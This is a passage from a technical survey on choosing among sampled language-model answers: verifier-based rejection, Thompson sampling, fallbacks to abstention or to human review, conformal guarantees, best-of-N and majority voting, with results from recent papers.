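False acceptances seem to help the one-by-one method, because the system moves on from a problem it could not solve when a wrong program passes. The table doesn't include the harm of returning that program. In a similar test on multiple-choice questions with a 25% false acceptance rate, both methods levelled off at 63% correct, which implies that nearly all the other questions got wrong answers.

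To do better than rounds, the system needs information about which questions it can solve. Bae tested this by replaying stored attempts at 128 MATH problems. The weakest generator, Pythia-1.4B, solved 14% of them using rounds, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem. Using the past results of a related model, Pythia-6.9B, on the same problems raised that share to 27%.

The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which problem to attempt next. For each unsolved problem, it keeps a range of plausible solve rates, based on the related model's record and lowered after each failure. It draws one rate at random from each range and attempts the problem with the highest draw. Most attempts therefore go to problems that look solvable, but it still tries the others occasionally. Two other methods did about equally well, and none of the three helped much without the past results.

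Information that was easier to get was much less useful. When Bae had Gemini and Claude judge each problem's difficulty from its text, the gain on the Pythia models was at most 1.7 points. Their judgments predicted which problems stronger models would find hard much better than which ones the Pythia models would. Giving the hardest problems the highest cap, a common rule in published methods, never beat rounds and lost 4.4 points on formal proofs.

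The gain from Thompson sampling depended heavily on how often the verifier accepted wrong answers. In a separate set of replays, the gain was 11.1 points with no verifier errors, 10.1 with a 1% false acceptance rate, 6.7 with 2% and 0.6 with 5%. Pythia-1.4B solved only 1.3% of problems per attempt on average, so at a 5% rate about four in five answers accepted in the first round would be wrong. These false acceptances also remove the hopeless problems from the pool, which leaves Thompson sampling with little to improve. Rejecting 20% of correct answers at random did not reduce the gain.

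These results apply to questions that come up repeatedly, such as a benchmark that a developer runs on every new model, because a new question from a user has no past results. Past results can also mislead when most of the problems are easy. A newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 91% of a harder set in rounds but lost 4.2 points when the system relied on a larger model's record, because the system then directed attempts away from the few problems that still needed them. Giving the record less weight removed the loss.

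### Four fallbacks

Once the system stops asking, it can abstain, return the top-ranked rejected answer, ask a stronger model or ask a person. The table compares these options on the two-group example after three rejections. It assumes the stronger model is right on 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, and the person is always right. A right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores −1. The score leaves out the cost of the fallback.

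| If all three candidates fail | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 46% | 16% | 38% | 0.29 |
| Return the top-ranked rejected answer | 47% | 53% | 0% | −0.06 |
| Ask a stronger model | 63% | 37% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Ask a stronger model and check its answer | 61% | 18% | 21% | 0.43 |
| Ask a person | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0.67 |

Returning a rejected answer adds almost nothing here, even under the table's optimistic assumption that the ranking always puts a correct candidate first if there is one. After three rejections, only 4% of questions have a correct answer among the rejected candidates. This fallback makes more sense when the verifier is known to reject correct answers because of their format. In that case, a rejected answer may be about as good as an unchecked one, although a second verifier is a better way to find the correct answers that were rejected.

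The stronger model answers 65% of all questions correctly but only 45% of those that reach it, because 90% of those are hard. Returning its answers unchecked therefore scores slightly worse than abstaining. Checking them fixes this, unless the verifier accepts the stronger model's mistakes more often than the weaker model's, as the unit tests in the fifth section did.

*More Bang for the Buck* recommends running a cheap model in rounds and sending only the unsolved questions to a larger one. If cost didn't matter, it would be better to use the stronger model from the start. In the paper's tests on HumanEval, the small model solved a given share of the problems for the least money, even where a larger model needed fewer attempts.

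Even if the person is always right, 16% of the answers are still wrong, because those answers passed the check and never reached the person. *Resample or Reroute?* (2026) uses the term "stopping debt" for correct answers lost when the system accepts a wrong answer and stops, although another model had a correct one available.

A good fallback is also a reason to stop sooner. If it is worth F on average after its own cost, another try is worthwhile only if

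tp(B − F) > f(1 − p)(H + F) + c

Suppose the person's time costs half as much as a right answer is worth, so F is 0.5. The first try is then worth +0.04 and the second −0.03. Asking the model once and then the person scores 0.54, compared with 0.48 after three tries and 0.50 for going straight to the person. *SIFT* (2026) studies checks on a model's written reasoning and assigns abstention the cost of human review. The best abstention rate there varied widely with the cost of errors, reaching 40–50% where the cost of missing a fault was high.

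### Scoring abstentions

Plain accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, as Iyengar's success formula does. Guessing can then never lower a system's score, so this measure would favour returning the rejected answer in the table above. Precision can reward abstaining too often, because a system can raise it by answering only the easiest questions.

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, combine precision with a form of recall. They compare a model that can abstain with the original model that it came from. An abstention is unnecessary if the original model answered that question correctly, and recall is

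correct answers/(correct answers + unnecessary abstentions)

Their score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. One of their tests shows why recall matters. Qwen2.5-3B originally answered 55.5% of a set of trivia questions correctly. When it abstained whenever its sampled answers disagreed, its precision rose from 58% to 90%, but its recall was 27% and it answered only 14.8% of the questions correctly.

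F1 still depends on an unstated judgment about how much a wrong answer matters. For Gemma-2-9B, abstaining on disagreement gave 74.0% correct and 11.3% wrong, with an F1 of 90.4. Training the model to decline questions it had previously got wrong gave 64.3% correct and 6.9% wrong, with an F1 of 86.4. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the first method is also better, with 62.7 points per 100 questions against 57.4. If a wrong answer loses four points, the second is better, with 36.7 against 28.8. A developer who knows roughly how harmful errors are should therefore use B and H directly, and report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions so that others can apply their own values.

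### Conformal language modeling

A developer could choose a cap and a passing threshold by trying many settings on labelled questions, but the setting that looks best may just have been lucky. Conformal methods allow for this and give a guarantee about new questions. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, apply the idea to a system that returns a set of answers:

1. Draw an answer, up to a limit of 20 in their experiments.
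2. Discard it if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it to the set.
3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. If not, draw again.

Each of the three tests (quality, similarity and confidence) has a threshold. For every combination of thresholds, the developer counts how many labelled questions end with no acceptable answer in the set, then uses a statistical test to check whether the true failure rate could plausibly exceed a chosen limit ε. For example, with 100 labelled questions and a limit of 10%, a single combination could fail on at most four questions and still pass at the 95% level. Testing many combinations requires a stricter standard. If no combination passes, the method abstains from the whole task.

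The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled questions, at least a fraction 1 − ε of new questions will get a set containing an acceptable answer. The other answers in the set may all be wrong, so someone still has to pick out the acceptable one. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the system can still fail much more often on hard ones.

The guarantee mainly assumes that the labelled and new questions are independent draws from the same source, which would no longer hold if users began asking different kinds of questions. Poor scores do not affect the guarantee, but they make the sets larger or cause the method to abstain. In tests on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average failure rate stayed within the limit.

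A 2026 successor, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues), is closer to rejection-based selection because it returns one answer or abstains. A second model rates each claim in an answer between 0 and 1, and the system accepts the answer if the product of the ratings reaches a threshold calibrated on labelled answers. Abstention has a fixed probability, 10% in the paper's experiments, so in effect the system has a 10% chance of abstaining before each draw. If half the answers pass, it abstains 18% of the time, and if one in 20 passes, it abstains 69% of the time.

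The guarantee limits the average error of what the system returns. It is exact when the system chooses from a fixed number of sampled answers, as in the experiments, and approximate when the system can keep sampling without a limit. It again requires new questions to resemble the labelled ones. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels, so "error" in these experiments means what GPT-5.4 judged to be an error.

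Emmenegger and colleagues compared this with an earlier conformal method that deletes doubtful claims from a finished answer. Both methods kept errors within the limit. On MATH, deletion left many solutions incomplete when the target for correctness was 60% or higher, while the new method's solutions were more complete when it answered. On biographies, a judge model rated the shortened answers higher overall because it scored abstentions low.

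Abstentions count as error-free in this guarantee, so the guarantee does not limit the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. If the limit is 10% and the system abstains on 60% of questions, up to a quarter of the answers it gives could be wrong.

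## Is taking the first pass better than scoring every candidate or voting?

Taking the first answer that passes usually gives the most accuracy per call if the verifier is reasonably reliable and the user can wait. Best-of-N always returns an answer and can run all its calls at once, but it relies heavily on the verifier's highest scores being accurate. Majority vote needs no verifier, but it works only when the generator gives the correct answer more often than any other.

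### The methods on one question

The table applies each method to the running example (p = 0.3, t = 0.9, f = 0.1) with at most five candidates. Best-of-N uses the same pass-or-fail verdicts and picks at random among the candidates that passed, or among all five if none did. A vote's result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed, so the table shows two cases.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average candidates |
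|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 69% | 18% | 13% | 2.6 |
| Best-of-5 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 5 |
| Vote, wrong answers all different | 54% | 46% | 0% | 5 |
| Vote, one wrong answer given half the time | 30% | 70% | 0% | 5 |

Best-of-5 is less than one percentage point more accurate than taking the first pass, but it draws almost twice as many candidates and returns many more wrong answers. The extra wrong answers come from the 13% of cases in which no candidate passes. Rejection-based selection abstains in those cases, while best-of-N returns a rejected answer, which is nearly always wrong. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum score for best-of-N.

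With 25 candidates, voting picks the right answer almost every time if the wrong answers are all different, but only 13% of the time if half of the generator's answers are the same wrong one.

The methods also require different things of a verifier. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification, which judges each candidate independently. A scorer that rates answers too high on some questions and too low on others can still rank the candidates for one question correctly, but a fixed passing threshold would be too low for the first kind of question and too high for the second.

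### Equal computation

Dorner and colleagues compared rejection-based selection with best-of-N when both draw the same number of candidates on average. They prove that rejection is at least as accurate on any question for which the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that answers with higher scores are at least as likely to be right. A pass-or-fail check meets this condition if it is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one (t > f).

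In the running example, rejection without a cap draws 2.9 candidates on average and is right 79% of the time. Best-of-3 is right only 58% of the time, and best-of-N needs about ten candidates to reach 78%. Best-of-N always draws N candidates, even when the first is good, whereas rejection stops at the first pass and uses the saved calls on questions where the early candidates fail.

The advantage disappears as computation increases. With very many candidates, the best one almost certainly scores at the very top of the verifier's range, and a very strict threshold accepts only answers that score there too. Both methods therefore approach the same accuracy. With a pass-or-fail check, that accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is 79% in the example.

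The team tested this on GSM8K and MATH500, using Qwen3-1.7B to write answers and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B to check them. The verifier reasoned about each answer and scored it from 0 to 10 five times, and the final score was the average. Rejection could try at most 25 candidates, and an abstention counted as a wrong answer. On both datasets, rejection was more accurate when the average number of candidates was small, and best-of-N caught up when it was larger. This supports applying the result to whole sets of questions, although the proof covers only one question at a time. Concavity may not be necessary in practice, since rejection also beat best-of-N on a question where the curve of a small Llama verifier was partly non-concave.

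Iyengar measured the saving from early stopping differently, by simulating attempts at programming contest problems with the public tests as the verifier. Stopping at the first accepted program saved 5–25% of the budget and gave about the same success rate as using all of it. The saving was small because most of the problems never got an accepted program, so the attempts at them used the whole budget.

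### Variable calls and parallel running

Best-of-N has two practical advantages that a comparison of average computation leaves out. First, a developer can fix the number of calls in advance by choosing N, whereas with rejection it depends on the threshold and on chance. In the running example, the uncapped system uses 2.9 calls on average but more than ten for one question in 64. Second, best-of-N can send all its calls at once. Rejection has to check each answer before deciding whether to continue, unless it sends calls in small batches, some of which may be unnecessary.

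*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) combines taking the first pass with choosing the highest score. The model writes many solutions at the same time. Whenever one reaches a word such as "Wait", the system copies the solution so far, prompts the copy for a final answer and scores that answer. If a score passes a threshold, the system stops all the solutions and returns that answer. If none does, it returns the highest-scoring answer at the end.

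The verifier is a small network that processes all the candidates together, so it can use agreement between them as evidence. On difficult math problems, it matched the accuracy of verifiers that evaluate each solution separately and took less than half the time. However, it needs the generator's internal states, which commercial APIs do not provide.

### Average precision and the very highest scores

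Either best-of-N or rejection can be more accurate when both draw the same number of candidates, because they rely on different parts of the verifier's score range. Iyengar proves that as the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the precision at the highest score, while the accuracy of rejection approaches the average precision over all scores above the threshold.

Suppose 34 of 100 candidates score 8 or more out of 10, and 27 of those are right. Returning the first candidate that scores at least 8 gives 79% accuracy. If five candidates score 10, best-of-N with many candidates gives 60% accuracy when three of those five are right and 100% when all five are.

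In Iyengar's tests, the better method depended on the benchmark. On MATH-500, picking the answer scored highest by Weaver, the combined verifier described in the fifth section, was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judge models. On GPQA, Weaver did worse than a single judge call, though the evidence there conflicts, as that section explained. Both comparisons change the verifier as well as the selection method, so they don't isolate the effect of the selection method.

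A fairer test used the same verifier for both methods, on software fixes written by an agent for SWE-bench Verified. With two or more attempts, returning the highest-scoring fix beat rejection at all three thresholds tested. Both methods drew the same fixed number of candidates, so rejection gained nothing by stopping early, and its abstentions counted as failures. Dorner and colleagues instead matched the average number of candidates, so the two results don't contradict each other.

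### Why best-of-N can get worse with more candidates

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The outcome depends mostly on average scores when there are few candidates and on extreme scores when there are many. If wrong answers have a lower average score but a wider spread, accuracy rises with N and then falls towards zero.

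For scores that follow normal distributions, they estimate the turning point as

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, c stands for correct and w for wrong. Suppose right answers average 7 points with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The formula gives n* ≈ 7. With p = 0.3, the top-scoring answer is right 30% of the time with one candidate, 54% with seven and 24% with 100. Reducing the standard deviation of the wrong answers to 1.5 moves the turning point to about 3,000, so small errors in measuring the spread matter a lot.

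Rejection has the same weakness if the threshold is too strict. In this example, accepting answers that score above 7 gives 57% accuracy, but accepting only those above 10 gives 9%. The two theories are consistent here, since Dorner and colleagues prove that more candidates can make best-of-N worse only if the ROC curve is not concave. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing a moderate threshold or a small N, but needs labelled answers to find either.

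Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on Brown and colleagues' collection of 10,000 answers per problem. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, so the conditions for a decline in accuracy seem to be common. This may also explain why Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall beyond 400 solutions.

They also propose a way to stop early without labels. After at least 32 candidates, the system fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents right answers. If the other is wider, the system calculates n* and stops once it has drawn that many candidates. With the reward model that declined most often, this improved accuracy and saved computation on the problems where more candidates lowered accuracy, but it didn't improve accuracy on the others. The assumption would fail on questions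 where wrong answers score higher on average.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work with a similar conclusion. According to that work, the reward from best-of-N may stop improving as N grows, and a variant of rejection sampling reduces this problem.

### When voting works

Voting is the natural choice when there is no verifier and the answers are short enough to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't work directly on essays or programs, because two good answers rarely match word for word.

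More votes only bring the result closer to the generator's most common answer. In Iyengar's analysis of the MATH problems from the first section, voting therefore levelled off near 43%, even though coverage reached 98%. On more than half of the problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once but gave a particular wrong answer more often.

Choosing an answer with a poor verifier can be less accurate than voting. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, drew eight answers to each of 300 math questions from small Qwen2.5 models, then compared prompting the same model to choose the best answer with returning the most common one. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, voting was more accurate by 8 and 11 percentage points on two benchmarks. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the lead was only 1 to 2 points, too small to rule out chance. These models weren't trained as verifiers,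 so the result is weak evidence about how a trained verifier would compare.

Such a verifier can do much better than a vote. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second model to estimate how likely the generator's reasoning was, given its answer. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, selecting by this score was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for voting. A short program could check these answers exactly, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about voting than as a reason to train a verifier for Countdown.

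Voting can be less accurate than taking one answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on hard science questions. On one set, voting over 64 answers raised the Llama model's accuracy from 25% to 30% but slightly lowered the Qwen model's. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated how a system would perform if it always knew whether to vote over five answers or keep a single one. It would be more accurate than always voting in all 12 of their test cases, with less than a third of the compute.

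No real system has that knowledge, but a system can look for signs of it. Yang and colleagues used signals from the model's first answer to skip 45–99% of the votes, cutting computation by 36–79%. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, a rule based on agreement among the early answers needed about 40 to 46 answers instead of 64, with practically the same accuracy as the full vote.

Voting can also be set up to return an answer only if enough candidates agree. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared a unanimous vote of eight answers from Qwen3-14B with a verifier that either certifies an answer or declines. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers the verifier certified were right (88%), compared with 29 of 35 (83%) for the unanimous vote. The difference is fewer than two answers in 35, so it could easily be due to chance. The two methods generated about the same number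 of output tokens, but the verifier processed about 72,000 input tokens per problem, roughly 11 times as many as the eight votes.

### A cheap filter before a costly ranking

When a full test suite is slow to run, a system can reject obvious failures with a quick check and rank only the rest. In *Reward Models Enable Scalable Code Verification by Trading Accuracy for Throughput*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried this on programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows how often the top-ranked of 64 programs was correct. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters.

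| Selection method | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 6.4% | 80.8% | 69.3% |
| One test, then most frequent program | 15.7% | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| One test, then reward model | 16.9% | 86.0% | 76.8% |
| Ten tests, then most frequent program | 17.1% | 92.5% | 86.1% |
| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.1% | 89.6% | 86.6% |
| All tests | 20.7% | 96.0% | 90.0% |

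The paper's main result is that filtering and then ranking was on average 11.65 times as fast as running every test and 8.33% less accurate. But most of the improvement over the reward model came from the tests. After ten tests, the reward model was about one point better on CodeContests than choosing the most frequent program, slightly better on MBPP and three points worse on HumanEval. It was also slower, processing 73 programs per second on HumanEval compared with 651. A developer with even a few tests should therefore try them without a reward model first.

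The same filter would also help rejection-based selection. If a program fails a one-second test, there is no need to run a ten-minute one, and removing that program early does not change which program is the first to pass both.

### Self-checking at scale

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used a combination that takes much more compute. They drew 200 answers per question from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and had the same model check each answer up to 50 times. Each answer's score was the share of checks it passed. If several answers scored within 0.05 of the best, the model compared them in pairs.

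| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote of 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 answers with self-checking | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

The numbers are counts of correct answers from a single run, so the differences on the 15 AIME competition problems are especially uncertain. The methods also used different amounts of computation, but increasing the number of votes from 200 to 1,000 hardly changed voting's results, so it probably would not have caught up even with a larger budget.

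One AIME problem shows how scoring can succeed where voting fails. The correct answer, 601, appeared once in 200 attempts, while the wrong answer 1 appeared 124 times. Self-checking gave the solution with the answer 601 a score of 0.98, and no solution with the answer 1 scored above 0.36. Rejection-based selection with a threshold of 0.9 would also have returned 601, but would have needed about 200 attempts on average. With a threshold of 0.7, it would have been right at most half the time, because at least one solution with a different wrong answer scored 0.76.

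Zhao and colleagues also found that, for questions with at least one correct answer among the candidates, selection became more accurate as the number of candidates grew. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a clearly written correct solution, which is easier to verify. It also helped to show the verifier other candidates and have it rewrite a solution as a formal proof before judging it.

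The full procedure costs an estimated $650 per AIME question. Discarding weak answers after ten checks would reduce this to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks would reduce it to $12. But checking with Flash lost much of the advantage over voting. It got 456 MATH questions right, compared with 460 for voting, and 119 LiveBench Math questions right, one more than voting.

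### Testing the choice on a small sample

A developer who has some questions with known answers can use them to choose a method instead of relying on a rule of thumb. Iyengar drew a few dozen candidates for each question in a labelled sample, measured how often the generator and verifier were right, and used the success formula to plan how to spend a budget on new questions. The table shows, for the paper's main tests, how many percentage points each approach fell below the best choice in hindsight.

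| Approach | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fitted on the labelled sample | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Always one judge call per candidate | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Always nine judge calls per candidate | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Always the strongest model | 0.9 | 12.7 |
| Equal use of all models | 2.3 | 16.7 |
| Most accurate model for its cost | 3.4 | 20.7 |

Every fixed rule scored at least 2.5 points below the plan in some setting, though a few matched or slightly beat it in others. The largest losses exaggerate the benefit of planning. For example, "always the strongest model" did badly on MATH partly because the smallest budgets were too small for even one answer from that model, so the system returned nothing, which any developer would notice.

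The choice of threshold for the SWE-bench fixes is a more realistic case. With only one attempt, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected correct fixes. The plan used no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. It lost 0.3 points on average, compared with 2.6 for a fixed threshold of 0.5. But a version of the plan that assumed the verifier was equally accurate on every issue lost 2.4 points, almost as many as the fixed threshold.

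The sample must be representative of the questions, generator and verifier that the system will use. Without such a sample, the following table is a reasonable starting point.

| Situation | Method to try | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An exact check, such as a proof checker | First pass | Drawing more candidates after a pass adds cost but no accuracy |
| A good but imperfect check, and wrong answers do harm | First pass, with a low cap and abstention | It can decline to answer, and late passes are less reliable |
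| A scorer whose highest scores are reliable, and little time to wait | Best-of-N | All calls can run at once |
| A scorer that gives some wrong answers very high scores | First pass with a moderate threshold, or best-of-N with a small N | More candidates or a stricter threshold would favour those wrong answers |
| No verifier, and short answers that are usually right | Majority vote | The correct answer is probably the most common |
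| No verifier, and wrong answers do harm | Vote that requires strong agreement | It can abstain when the candidates disagree |
| A few quick tests and a slow full check | Quick tests, then the full check on what remains | The slow check runs on fewer candidates |
| A valuable question with a rare correct answer and no exact check | Many candidates with repeated self-checking | A vote would miss the rare answer |
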